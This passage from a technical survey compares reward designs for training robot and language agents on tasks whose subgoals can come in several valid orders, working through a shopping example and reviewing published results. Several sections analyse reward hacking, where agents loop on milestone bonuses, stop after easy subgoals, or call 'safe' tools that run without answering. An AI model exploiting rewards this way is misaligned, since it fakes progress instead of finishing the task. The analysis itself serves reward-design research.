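| TemporalOT | 0.11 | 0.43 | 6.55 |
| ORCA from the start | 0.49 | 0.33 | 62.7 |
| ORCA after training with TemporalOT | 0.50 | 0.57 | 43.3 |

Huey and colleagues emphasise the improvements over TemporalOT, from 0.11 to 0.50 on Meta-world and from 6.55 to 43.3 on the humanoid. On the humanoid, however, ordinary transport did better than TemporalOT, so the gain over the best transport-based rival is about threefold, compared with more than sixfold over TemporalOT.

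The Meta-world results with the original video show a weakness of ORCA. In one task, the robot has to pick up a stick and push a bottle with it. When trained with ORCA from the start, the robot moved directly to the bottle. It already got partial credit for the earlier states because its arm was close to the stick, and it could earn more by matching the later ones. Starting with TemporalOT reduced this problem, because that reward makes the agent spend about equal time on each part of the demonstration. ORCA can therefore reward an agent for skipping a necessary step that looks similar to what it is already doing, even though it severely penalises some valid reorderings.

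### Learning from the agent's own successful runs

All these rewards compare the agent with a fixed demonstration, so a valid order that the demonstrator didn't use stays at a disadvantage, unless the evaluator checks facts separately. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, instead compare the agent with its own earlier runs. Their method needs only a test of whether each run succeeded. At step h, an agent that takes action a in state s earns

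r = R(s) + λ × clip(log(w⁺(s, a) / w⁻(s, a)))

R(s) is the outcome reward, which is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. w⁺ is the share of successful runs that took action a in state s at step h, and w⁻ is the same share for failed runs. The clip function keeps the logarithm between −β and β, and λ sets its weight. The reward is positive for choices that are more common in successful runs and negative for choices that are more common in failed runs. Strictly speaking, the method therefore matches state-action pairs, not states alone.

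Suppose the agent has completed the shopping task once in each of the six valid sequences and has failed six times with the sequence N O P A. Placing the order with only a notebook in the cart occurs in every failure and in no success, so it gets the lowest score, −β. The method therefore penalises the mistake itself, without any information about which steps depend on which.

But it doesn't treat all valid orders equally. Starting with the notebook occurs in 2 of 6 successes and in all the failures, so its score is log(1/3) = −1.10, unless clipping limits the penalty. Starting with the pens occurs in 2 of 6 successes and in no failure, so it gets the highest score, β. The agent would learn to start with the pens or the address, although starting with the notebook works just as well.

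Orders that haven't yet succeeded score worse, because Tsao and colleagues also assign −β to choices that occur in neither group. After six successes in randomly chosen valid orders, there is a 33% chance that none began with P A. In that case, setting the address after adding the pens would score as badly as placing the order too early. Unlike with a fixed demonstration, this can change, because the first successful run with that order is added to the comparison.

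### What the theorem guarantees

Tsao and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this combined reward also maximises the outcome reward. The proof assumes deterministic transitions, meaning an action in a given state always leads to the same next state. The starting state can be random.

Once the agent can no longer succeed in the steps that remain, it is in a state that no successful run has visited at that step. It then receives −λβ, the lowest possible value, at every remaining step. While success is still possible, the agent can earn at least that much per step, plus 1 for completing the task. A policy that makes success impossible therefore always earns less than it could have.

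Deterministic transitions ensure that a choice that once led to success can do so again. If the shop sometimes lost an address change at random, a careless choice might appear in successful runs only by luck, and the reward could then encourage the agent to repeat it.

The theorem guarantees that the best policy succeeds, but other successful policies may score lower. With commuting subgoals, the agent may therefore come to prefer one valid order, which is harmless as long as the customer doesn't care about the order. The theorem also covers only policies that fully maximise the reward. During training, the agent may still favour an order that happened to succeed earlier over another valid order with a low score.

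In the theory, Tsao and colleagues count separately for each time step. This makes little difference when only the order of subgoals changes, if the state records everything the agent has done and each subgoal always takes the same number of actions. The agent then has both items in the cart after two steps, whichever it added first. But if the agent first looks at the empty cart, it reaches every later state one step late, and perhaps no successful run was in those states at that time.

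The time step also matters if the state is only the current screen. Suppose every successful run so far added the pens at step 2. An agent that takes the same action on the same screen at step 1 would get the lowest score. Counting over all time steps together would avoid this, but the evaluator would be less able to detect actions taken too early.

Counting doesn't work for camera images because they almost never repeat exactly. Tsao and colleagues therefore train a classifier to distinguish choices in successful runs from choices in failed ones, and calculate the ratio from its output. They use one classifier for all time steps. Giving it the time step as an input didn't improve results on average.

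They tested the method mainly by improving robot policies that already had some skill. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks from the LIBERO-90 benchmark, the initial policy succeeded in 1% to 55% of attempts, depending on the task. With the new reward, average success in each of the three kitchens rose above 80%, and training was faster than with the outcome reward alone. For π₀, a larger robot model, training needed about half as many steps to reach 90% success. On a real robot arm, success with the method exceeded 80% on three tasks: putting toy corn in a pot, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth. With the outcome reward alone, the robot did not improve at the first two tasks.

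Adding new successes to the comparison during training helped on the simulated kitchen tasks, where a variant that kept only the successes from the initial policy's first 20 runs did worse. If subgoals could come in any order, that variant would also keep favouring whichever orders happened to succeed first. When the robot started from scratch with 200 successful demonstrations of simple tasks, the method did no better than an older one that compares the agent with the fixed demonstrations. Tsao and colleagues didn't separately test tasks whose subgoals can come in any order, so it's unclear how quickly the method would come to accept every order.

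## Step rewards for progress in any valid order

When the valid orders are known in advance, an evaluator can turn the partial order into a reward before training starts, without waiting for the agent to discover each one. But the value of an action depends on what came before it. Submitting the purchase is right only when both items are in the cart and the new address is set, and the current screen may not show whether both conditions are met.

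### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a way to define such rewards. A reward machine is a finite automaton that tracks progress through a task and pays the agent on its transitions. It has four parts:

- **States:** a finite set of stages of the task, one of which is the start.
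- **Labels:** facts or events that a labelling function reads from the environment, such as "the notebook is in the cart".
- **Transitions:** a rule that gives the next state for each state and label.
- **Rewards:** a number for each transition.

During training the agent receives the machine's state along with the environment's, so it can learn to act differently at different stages even when the screen looks the same.

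The machine for the single reference N P A O has five states, one for the start and one after each step. The machine for the partial order has nine, one for each progress state. In both machines, an event with no transition from the current state changes nothing.

| Trajectory | Single reference (5 states) | Partial order (9 states) |
|---|---|---|
| N P A O | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal |
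| P A N O | Advances once, at N | Reaches the goal |
| N O P A | Advances three times | Advances three times |

The five-state machine's first transition requires N, so it ignores P and A at the start of P A N O. It never reaches the goal, even though the customer gets everything.

The nine-state machine shares a weakness with CRAB's checkpoints. If the agent does N O P A and then places a second order, the machine reaches the goal, even though the notebook is on its way to the old address. Adding a tenth state for failure, which the machine enters when the agent orders too early and can never leave, solves this.

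Someone also has to write the labelling function for each environment and task. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) avoids this with machines that apply logical formulas directly to the agent's observations. These machines produced the same results as ordinary reward machines, but someone still has to supply the formulas or the agent has to learn them.

### Building the machine from plans

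A planner can generate the machine from a model of the task's actions. In *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Illanes, Yan and colleagues used this approach to train a controller that chooses the agent's next subtask. They developed it further in *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In one of their example tasks, the agent must visit four locations in any order, and a machine built from a sequential plan would allow only one of the 24 possible orders. They found that agents performed better when trained with machines built from partial-order plans than with machines built from sequential plans.

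A single partial-order plan still fixes which steps the agent takes. Varricchione and colleagues therefore build what they call a maximally permissive reward machine from all the partial-order plans for a goal. For their bridge task, the three kinds of machine allow the following:

- **One sequential plan:** gather wood, gather iron and use the factory, in exactly that order.
- **One partial-order plan:** gather wood and iron in either order, then use the factory.
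- **All partial-order plans:** build either the iron bridge or the rope bridge, gathering the materials for it in either order.

Their algorithm finds all the plans by working backwards from the goal. It picks a condition that no step in the plan produces yet and tries every action that could produce it. If another step would undo the condition, the algorithm orders that step earlier or later. It then backtracks to explore the remaining choices. The number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

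The machine can also become large, because its states record the sequence of situations the agent has passed through. Getting the notebook and then the pens leads to a different state from getting the pens first. The machine has 17 states for the shopping task and 9,864,102 for a task with ten subgoals that can be done in any order before a final step. Merging sequences that complete the same subgoals leaves only the progress states, which reduces these counts to nine and 1,025. This loses nothing in the shopping task, because the valid next steps depend only on which steps are done.

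### What permissive machines guarantee

Varricchione and colleagues' machine gives no reward for individual milestones. The agent gets 0 for the action that reaches the goal and −1 for every other action, so its total reward is highest when it finishes quickly. A permissive machine helps when some orders are shorter than others.

Suppose the shopping agent starts on the page for pens, and changing pages takes one action. Adding the pens first lets it finish in seven actions, for a total of −6. If the machine requires the notebook first, the agent has to leave the page and come back, which takes eight actions and gives −7.

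Their first theorem is that the best policy an agent can learn with the maximally permissive machine earns at least as much reward as the best policy with any single partial-order plan, which in turn earns at least as much as the best policy with a single sequential plan. The proof is that any policy a stricter machine allows is also available under a more permissive one. The comparison between partial-order and sequential plans therefore holds only if the sequence is a linear extension of the partial order. For example, a partial-order plan for the rope bridge can do worse than a sequential plan for the iron bridge if iron is nearby and grass is far away.

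A second theorem shows that the best policy under the permissive machine is also a fastest policy in the environment if the planning model is adequate for the goal. The model is adequate if it can express the goal and if a fastest way of reaching the goal passes through the steps of some plan, in an order that plan allows. If the model left out grass, the machine would not include the rope bridge, and the guarantee would fail wherever the rope bridge is quicker.

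The experiments used CraftWorld, the game from the bridge example, with three tasks: build a bridge, collect gold, and collect either gold or a gem. Each agent trained for 10 million steps on one of ten maps per task. In all three tasks, agents with the maximally permissive machine earned the most reward, followed by agents with a single partial-order plan and then agents with a single sequential plan.

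The set-up favoured permissive machines, because Varricchione and colleagues chose maps on which the quickest plan depended on the starting position, and their figures for single plans pool the well-suited plans with the badly suited ones. On one map for the third task, the agent with the permissive machine collected a gem in 60 steps, the same number as an agent with only the gem plan. An agent with only the rope-bridge plan took 63 steps, and one with only the iron-bridge plan still couldn't complete the task at the end of training. The advantage of the permissive machine is that nobody has to know the right plan beforehand.

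However, agents with the permissive machine took longer to reach their final performance in every task, especially the third, because they had more alternatives to explore.

### How milestone bonuses go wrong

Rewarding each milestone would give the agent earlier feedback, but it can also change which behaviour earns the most reward. This is clearest when the agent can repeat a step in a loop. Suppose each of the four shopping steps earns a reward of 1 whenever it happens, and each further action multiplies later rewards by a discount factor γ of 0.9. Completing N P A O earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44. Adding and removing the notebook forever earns 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26, so the best policy never places an order.

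Rewarding each milestone only the first time removes the loop. A reward machine whose transitions only move forward does this automatically. *From History to State* also uses one-time bonuses in its simulated science experiments. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, its rules give 0.15 for each required product option the agent selects, such as a colour or size. They deduct 0.25 for buying before all the options are set and 0.10 for going back and forth between two actions. In effect, this is a partial order in which the agent can select the options in any order but must buy last. Training with these bonuses and penalties gave 76.8% success, compared with 72.2% with only the final reward.

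One-time bonuses can still distort the order, because discounting favours early payments. Suppose setting the address takes three actions if the agent does it first, but four if it does it after adding the items. The quickest route sets the address first and takes six actions in total:

| Route | Milestones reached at actions | Discounted bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Address first | 3, 4, 5 and 6 | 2.79 |
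| Items first | 1, 2, 6 and 7 | 3.02 |

The agent earns more by taking the slower route, since it collects the two easy bonuses sooner.

The agent may also learn to stop after the easy subgoals. In a GRPO group where one attempt completes three of the four steps and the other three attempts complete one each, the best attempt gets the same advantage as a full success among three complete failures. This helps early in training, when no attempt does better. But if the last step is difficult, the agent can become very reliable at filling the cart without ever placing the order.

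### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of step reward that avoids all three problems. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), they give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the shopping task, Φ could be the number of subgoals that are currently done, much like a count of facts in fact-by-fact match. The agent then gains when it completes a subgoal and pays when it undoes one. Over a trajectory of T actions, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

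[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes and only its two ends remain. Here is what the agent earns under each scheme for adding, removing and re-adding the notebook, with γ = 0.9:

| Action | Φ before and after | Bonus every time | Bonus first time only | Potential-based |
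|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 0 → 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Remove | 1 → 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Add again | 0 → 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Discounted total | | 1.81 | 1 | 0.729 |

An agent that adds the notebook once and then looks at the cart twice also gets 0.729 from potential-based shaping, so the detour earns nothing extra. This requires the factor γ in the formula. If adding the notebook gave a reward of 1 and removing it gave a penalty of 1, the penalty would come one action later and count for only 0.9, so the agent would gain 0.1 by adding the notebook and removing it again.

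Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal, and that any other shaping reward can do so in some environment. In tasks that end, the potential Φ must be zero once the episode is over, so the shaping total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does.

With γ = 1, for example, an agent that completes the shopping task in any valid order earns shaping rewards of +1, +1, +1 and −3, plus the reward for success. An agent that stops after three subgoals also gets −3 when the episode ends, so its shaping rewards sum to zero. If the final potential stayed at 3, the agent would keep the +3 and could again prefer to stop early.

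The potential-based shaping that provides this guarantee doesn't help language agents trained with the simplest form of GRPO, which compares the total rewards of whole attempts. Shaping adds the same constant to each total, and subtracting the group's mean removes it, so the agent still learns nothing from a group of failed attempts, however far each one got. Potential-based shaping mainly helps methods that assign credit to individual steps. Three recent methods for language agents instead use milestone or progress rewards that don't cancel out, so they can learn from partial success but lack the guarantee. They differ in how freely the agent can order the subgoals.

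### Milestones in a fixed order

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) presents ADMIRE, which extracts milestones from the agent's own successful runs. GPT-4o summarises one successful run as a list of milestones and revises the list when the agent finds a better route. A pointer marks the next milestone. At each step, the evaluator compares a description of the agent's action with that milestone alone and advances the pointer if their similarity exceeds 0.75.

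The milestones must therefore come in a fixed order. If the list is taken from N P A O, the valid trajectory P A N O hits only one milestone, while the invalid N O P A hits three, as with the five-state machine.

The effect on training depends on whether the attempt succeeds. In a successful attempt, all steps share the outcome reward, and only steps that hit a milestone get a bonus. In a failed attempt, every step gets a reward equal to the share of milestones reached, and steps that hit a milestone also get a bonus. The weight on the milestone reward starts at 0.3 and slowly decreases during training, so the outcome reward limits the harm while many attempts fail.

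Once most attempts succeed, the order of the list matters more. Suppose a group consists of the attempts N P A O and P A N O, and every hit has a similarity of 1. All steps have the same outcome reward, so they differ only in the bonus. After normalisation, the five steps with a bonus get an advantage of +0.77 and the three without one get −1.29. The agent learns not to start with the pens, although both attempts succeeded. The bonus's small weight doesn't prevent this, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Revising the list doesn't help if neither order is better, because the list can hold only one.

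On AndroidWorld, ADMIRE nevertheless did better than the other rewards:

| Reward in training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 18.1% | 32.8% |
| Outcome only | 26.7% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4o scores each step | 27.5% | 36.2% |
| ADMIRE | 31.0% | 44.0% |

The larger model solved five more tasks when trained with ADMIRE than with outcome rewards. Of the 21 tasks rated hard, it solved 4 with ADMIRE and 2 with outcome rewards. Other models of this size now do considerably better. *Learn How to Act from Your Own Interactions* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists one with 7 billion parameters at 66.4%.

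Zheng and colleagues also tested milestones that people wrote once and never revised. With these, the larger model scored 41.4% on AndroidWorld, three tasks fewer than with the adaptive list. On a second benchmark, the fixed milestones did slightly better than the adaptive list, with 63.0% against 61.1%. A fixed list can stop rewarding an agent that finds another way to do the task. In one note-deletion task, for example, the agent rarely hit the later milestones once it had found its own route.

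In their ablations, the share of milestones reached was the most important part of the reward for failed attempts. Adding the same share to the reward for successful attempts lowered performance. Raising the initial weight of the milestone reward to 0.9 also lowered performance, probably because the milestones then outweighed the task.

Human raters gave the generated milestones an average of 4.42 out of 5. One criterion was whether an agent could carry out the milestones in the listed order. Any valid order meets that criterion, so the high rating doesn't show that the listed order was necessary.

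### Progress along several recipes

*ProgRM* (2025) allows more than one order of steps. It collects successful runs of a task and groups those with a long common subsequence. The steps shared by all the runs in a group form a recipe. To label a new run, it picks the recipe that the run completes most fully. A step that matches position k in a recipe of length L gets a progress label of k/L, and any other step keeps the label of the previous match. A language model then learns to predict these labels, and the agent's reward at each step is the increase in predicted progress.

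Each recipe has a fixed order, but the order can differ between recipes. If N P A O is the only recipe, the labels for P A N O are 2/4, 3/4, 3/4 and 1. The agent gets no credit for the notebook but still reaches full progress, so the method is more forgiving than a pointer. With the same recipe, N O P A ends at 3/4.

Grouping can also go wrong when steps commute. N P A O and P A N O share three of their four steps in order. If the similarity threshold is below 3/4, they may end up in the same group, and their recipe becomes P A O. This recipe omits the notebook although both runs added it, so an agent that forgets the notebook would still reach a progress label of 1.

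The rewards add up to the progress at the end of the run minus the progress at the start, so undoing and redoing progress earns no net reward. They resemble potential-based shaping with γ = 1, except that the final potential doesn't return to zero, so an agent that stops three quarters of the way keeps most of the reward.

The experiments used 150 test tasks in the Android app of WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. In one version, the progress labels came from milestones built into the benchmark instead of from recipes.

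| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Imitation of successful runs | 56.00% |
| Reward for matching recorded actions | 58.00% |
| Learned prediction of the outcome | 58.67% |
| Progress, labels from recipes | 59.33% |
| Progress, labels from built-in milestones | 62.00% |

Recipes led to only two more successes than matching recorded actions and one more than predicting the outcome, while the built-in milestones led to six more than action matching. The milestone labels were also more reliable. With them, the model's average error in predicted progress at key steps was 0.036, compared with 0.126 with recipes, and it mistook a failure for a success in 1.33% of runs instead of 7.33%. With recipes, the model sometimes gave a high score to an agent that had downvoted an article the user wanted upvoted.

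Agents trained on progress repeated useless actions less often than the others. Rewarding the gain over the last three steps instead of only the last step lowered success from 62.00% to 54.00%, because a useless action can then also be rewarded for earlier progress.

### Milestones in any order

BEACON, the method in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), detects milestones from changes in the environment, such as the agent picking up an object. It doesn't specify which milestone comes first, so P A N O gets credit for all four steps. N O P A gets credit for three, provided the detector for O checks what the order contains.

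BEACON cuts each attempt into segments that end at a milestone. An action d steps before the milestone receives 0.95^d times the milestone reward, and actions after the last milestone receive no reward. Each action's advantage is the sum of two terms. The first compares whole attempts by outcome, as GRPO usually does. The second compares the action's reward with the average reward in the same segment across all attempts that got at least as far. A good early action can therefore receive credit even if the attempt later fails.

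BEACON numbers the segments by how many milestones the agent has reached, not by which ones. When one attempt starts with the notebook and another with the address, it compares two different subgoals. If the address takes three actions and the notebook takes one, the first action towards the address scores 0.07 below the average, instead of 0.05 below when both attempts start with the address. Comparing attempts only if they have completed the same set of subgoals and are working on the same next one would avoid this. The definition also doesn't limit how often the agent can be rewarded for the same milestone, so whether it can collect extra reward by looping depends on the detector.

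With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, BEACON reached 91.4% on the household tasks of ALFWorld, compared with 72.8% for GRPO. It also scored higher on WebShop (75.6% against 56.8%) and ScienceWorld (45.3% against 21.1%). The gain was largest on ALFWorld's long tasks, where success rose from 53.5% to 92.9%. The figures for tasks that require finding and placing two objects are identical, so the long tasks appear to be exactly the ones with two interchangeable subgoals. Part of the gain may come from accepting either order, but the experiments did not include a variant with a fixed order.

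Wang and colleagues did test other changes to the method:

| Variant | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| Detector misses half the milestones | 82.8% | 68.3% |
| Reward only for the action that reaches a milestone | 81.2% | 62.1% |
| Equal reward for every action in a segment | 71.8% | 64.1% |
| Attempts cut at random points | 74.2% | 57.6% |
| No comparison within segments (GRPO) | 72.8% | 56.8% |
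| No comparison of whole attempts | 23.4% | 67.9% |

Random cuts barely improve on GRPO, so most of the gain comes from cutting at real milestones. A detector that misses half of the milestones is still better than no detector.

The last row shows how much milestone rewards can depend on the final outcome. Without the comparison of whole attempts, success on ALFWorld falls far below that of GRPO, because the agent learns actions that reach milestones but then lead to failure. On WebShop, where an agent that reaches the milestones is more likely to buy the right product, the drop is only 7.7 points.

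## What training experiments on tool calls show

Kulkarni and colleagues make the most direct argument that an agent should learn more from a reward that accepts valid reorderings than from one that rejects them. They trained the same model with their own reward, TIER, which uses no reference trajectory, and with the reward from *ToolRL*, which uses one. TIER did far better, but the two rewards differ in much more than their treatment of order.

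### How TIER scores a sequence of calls

Kulkarni and colleagues call a reward trajectory-invariant if it depends only on what an evaluator can verify from the agent's calls and the tools, not on how closely the calls match a reference. Every valid solution then earns the maximum reward, regardless of the order in which the agent completes independent subgoals or which of several equivalent tools it uses. The evaluator still needs an expected answer for each task.

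TIER adds up four components for the whole sequence:

- **Format (0 or 1):** the evaluator can parse the output. Otherwise the total is 0.
- **Schema (0 to 3):** one point if every tool name exists, up to one for parameter names and up to one for parameter types. Each mismatch costs a quarter of a point, and a single invalid tool name reduces the whole component to 0.
- **Execution (0 or 1):** every call runs without an error.
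- **Answer (0 or 5):** the final output matches the expected answer.

The maximum is 10, which Kulkarni and colleagues rescaled to 1. They gave the answer half the weight because when it had less, the model learned to write well-formed calls that ran but produced wrong answers.

Suppose the answer check in the shopping task covers the contents and destination of the completed order. P A N O then scores 10/10, while N O P A scores 5/10 because all its calls run but the completed order is wrong. TIER separates the two trajectories without information about dependencies. Like other outcome checks, it would miss a refund issued before the customer agreed.

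### Accuracy by number of steps

To test the reward, Kulkarni and colleagues built DepthBench, which has 163 working tools and 1,710 queries that need between zero and six steps. A query needs zero steps when no available tool can answer it. One query is for Japanese restaurants in San Diego with ratings above 4.2. The agent has to find the restaurants first, but it can then filter by cuisine and rating in either order.

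They trained Qwen3-8B with each reward, keeping the other settings the same, and tested it on 766 queries with tools it had not seen in training. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Reward used in training | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and answer only | 94.38 | 1.25 | 3.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *ToolRL* | 90.00 | 14.74 | 17.33 | 24.44 | 0 | 0 |
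| TIER without schema | 87.29 | 12.63 | 6.67 | 2.22 | 0 | 0 |
| TIER without execution | 95.21 | 14.74 | 20.00 | 22.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Full TIER | 99.38 | 97.89 | 100 | 93.33 | 90 | 90 |
| No training, three examples in the prompt | 85.25 | 72.12 | 59.55 | 69.57 | 57.50 | 50.25 |

The total of 766 and the percentages for *ToolRL* and the three versions of TIER fit a test set with 95 two-step queries, 75 three-step queries, 45 four-step queries and ten each at five and six steps. Some figures in the other two rows don't fit these counts, so Kulkarni and colleagues may have measured those rows differently. If these counts are right, TIER's 90% at six steps is nine correct answers out of ten. The two-step result is more reliable because it comes from 95 queries, of which TIER answered 93 correctly and *ToolRL* 14.

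Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the failure of the *ToolRL* reward to the low rewards it gives correct solutions that differ from the reference. They argue that training therefore pushes the model away from these solutions, and that the problem grows with the number of valid paths.

### Whether penalised reorderings explain the collapse

The accuracy figures fit this explanation poorly. A task with two calls has at most two valid orders, and only one if the second call needs the first call's output. A reward that required the reference order would therefore still accept at least half of the correct attempts by an agent with no preference between the orders. Kulkarni and colleagues also define depth as the longest chain of dependent calls, by which a two-step task could include parallel calls and have more than two valid orders. But accuracy under the *ToolRL* reward rises between two and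 four steps, even though longer tasks generally allow more valid orders.

TIER without execution is an even stronger counterexample. It uses no reference trajectory, so it can't penalise a reordering, yet its results are almost the same as those of *ToolRL*. The reward for format and answer doesn't depend on the trajectory either, and it does worse still. Accepting every valid order is therefore not enough to prevent the collapse.

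A reward for format and answer may fall short because it gives too little information about failed attempts. When every attempt in a GRPO group gives the wrong answer, this reward can't distinguish a nearly correct solution from one that is far off, but schema and execution checks can. The two checks also constrain each other. Without the schema component, the model learned to send most queries to a few "safe" tools that reliably ran, whether or not they answered the question.

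It is still surprising that a component worth one point in ten raises two-step accuracy from 14.74% to 97.89%. Kulkarni and colleagues report a single figure for each reward, with no spread across repeated runs. This matters because performance on these tasks can improve abruptly during training. With full TIER and standard GRPO, the training reward stayed nearly flat from about step 100 to step 350, then rose sharply after step 400. A partial reward might therefore seem unable to teach composition only because one run never made that jump. Repeating each run several times would show how often this happens.

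Results on other benchmarks also point to causes besides order. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), the model trained with the *ToolRL* reward recognised only 0.81% of the cases in which no tool was suitable, down from 79.08% before training. This task involves no ordering. On NestFUL, a benchmark of nested tool calls, TIER scored 0.684 and *ToolRL* 0.476. NestFUL counts a solution as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so TIER's lead there can't come from finding valid alternatives.

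### What ToolRL's formula ignores

*ToolRL* adds a format score of 0 or 1 to a correctness score between −3 and 3:

correctness = 6 × (points earned / points possible) − 3

The agent earns up to one point for the overlap between the set of tool names it used and the set in the reference. Each reference call adds up to one point for its parameter names and one point for each correct parameter value. The evaluator pairs the agent's calls with the reference calls in whichever way gives the highest total.

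If the agent writes all four shopping calls in one list, P A N O and N O P A both earn the maximum of 4, so for this task the reward has the same weakness as set match.

Order can matter when the evaluator compares one step at a time. *ToolRL* splits its multi-step training trajectories into single steps and includes the earlier dialogue in the prompt. Suppose the first recorded step is N, a call that adds a product to the cart. P uses the same tool and parameter name but a different product, so starting with P earns 2 of 3 points and a correctness score of 1. Starting with A earns no points and a score of −3. Only N gets the full score of 3, although P and A are also valid first steps.

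Numbered references to earlier outputs can also make the reward sensitive to order. In DepthBench's restaurant query, each filter takes the output of the previous call, identified by its number. If the agent filters by rating before cuisine, these numbers change:

| Points for the restaurant query | Same order as the reference | Filters swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Parameter names | 3/3 | 3/3 |
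| Parameter values | 5/5 | 3/5 |
| Correctness score | 3 | 1.67 |

If the evaluator compares these arguments as written, the reward penalises the valid reordering. Kulkarni and colleagues' explanation may therefore account for some of the failures, but not for those on tasks with only one valid order. Replacing each number with the call it refers to would solve the problem when two independent calls feed a third, but not in the restaurant case, because each filter actually receives a different list.

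The reward worked in the original *ToolRL* experiments, where training raised Qwen2.5-7B's BFCL accuracy from 41.97% to 58.38% and improved its recognition of unsuitable tools. Kulkarni and colleagues used a different model and different training data, so this result doesn't settle why their run collapsed.

### Comparing graphs and giving partial credit

A reward can keep a reference solution without keeping its order, by comparing dependency graphs. Lu, Liu and Dong (2025), in *OrchDAG*, generate tasks from graphs of tool calls, then train a model to write such graphs itself. Their reward uses graph edit distance (GED), the lowest cost of turning one graph into another by inserting, deleting or relabelling nodes and inserting or deleting edges:

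reward = 1 − GED(predicted, reference) / [GED(predicted, empty) + GED(reference, empty)]

They add a score for correct formatting. A node matches only if the tool, parameter names and parameter values are all correct.

With a cost of 1 for every edit, the reference graph for the shopping task is 7 edits from the empty graph, because it has four nodes and three edges. Four possible plans would score as follows:

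| Plan | Edits needed | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| N, P and A each lead to O | 0 | 1 |
| N → P → A → O | 4 | 1 − 4/14 = 0.71 |
| N → O → P → A | 4 | 1 − 4/14 = 0.71 |
| N and A lead to O, without P | 2 | 1 − 2/12 = 0.83 |

The second plan gives the customer the right order but draws two edges that aren't needed and lacks two that are. It scores the same as the third plan, which places the order too early, and less than the fourth, which forgets the pens. The reward therefore doesn't depend on how a correct graph is written down, but it still penalises an agent that commits to one valid sequence. Unneeded edges may be less common in OrchDAG, where an edge means that one tool's output becomes another tool's input. That definition leaves out dependencies where no output is passed on, like the one between A and O. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet cover these implicit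 dependencies.

OrchDAG trained Qwen2.5-7B on its single-turn tasks and measured how often the model got the entire graph right. With the *ToolRL* reward, the model got about 60% of individual steps right but no complete query. With the graph reward and eight attempts per group, it got 40.2% of queries right after 45 training steps. But the output format also differed, since the *ToolRL* model wrote tool calls, which the evaluator converted to a graph, while the other model planned the graph directly.

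A narrower comparison kept the graph format and changed only the amount of partial credit. After 15 training steps, the graph reward reached 23%, while a reward that required the whole graph to match was still at 0. Neither reward depends on the order in which the model lists independent calls, so reordering can't explain the difference. Because the test was run after 15 steps, it doesn't show whether the stricter reward would have caught up with more training.

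*ToolRL* found that partial credit had a similar effect. Requiring the whole set of calls to match, instead of scoring names and parameters separately, lowered BFCL accuracy from 46.20% to 36.72% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 44.10% to 35.95% for a Llama model. For a larger Qwen model, the drop was only 1.6 points. None of these changes made the reward sensitive to the order of calls. If an experiment relaxes both the order requirement and the scoring of near misses, researchers can therefore easily attribute a gain to the wrong change.

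### Scoring coverage in dependency order

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis*, score the agent's calls directly against the dependencies:

coverage = (1/n) × Σ m(g) × o(g)

The sum runs over the n reference steps. m(g) is 1 if the agent made a matching call for step g, and o(g) is 1 if matching calls for all of g's prerequisites came earlier. P A N O scores 4/4, N O P A scores 3/4, and N P O scores 2/4, the same as under CRAB's activation rule.

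The result depends on what counts as a match. Cheng and colleagues compare only tool names and assign each reference step to the first matching call. If one tool adds both products to the cart, steps N and P match the same call, so an agent that forgets the pens still gets 4/4. A second component scores each call's structure and parameter values and checks that the call runs.

They compared the two components on 100 queries about hotels, flights and other travel services, using the same queries for training and testing. Turn accuracy is the share of turns the agent completes before its first failure:

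| Reward for Qwen3-8B | Turn accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 37.5% |
| Individual calls only | 32.2% |
| Coverage in dependency order only | 37.5% |
| Both | 52.1% |

When trained with the call reward alone, the model made good individual calls but stopped coordinating them. With coverage alone, it followed the right order, but many of its calls failed. The two components complement each other. However, the coverage component requires the model both to make all the necessary calls and to make them in a permitted order, and Cheng and colleagues didn't remove the order condition by itself. When they trained on separate synthetic data, the gain was much smaller, from 34.4% to 36.4% on 1,000 test queries.

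*Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same coverage formula with 20 simulated services whose state changes as the agent works. A language model labels each pair of tools as having an explicit dependency (one needs the other's output), an implicit dependency (one must run first to establish a state), or no dependency. The constraint between A and O could therefore appear in the paper's graph if the model labels it correctly.

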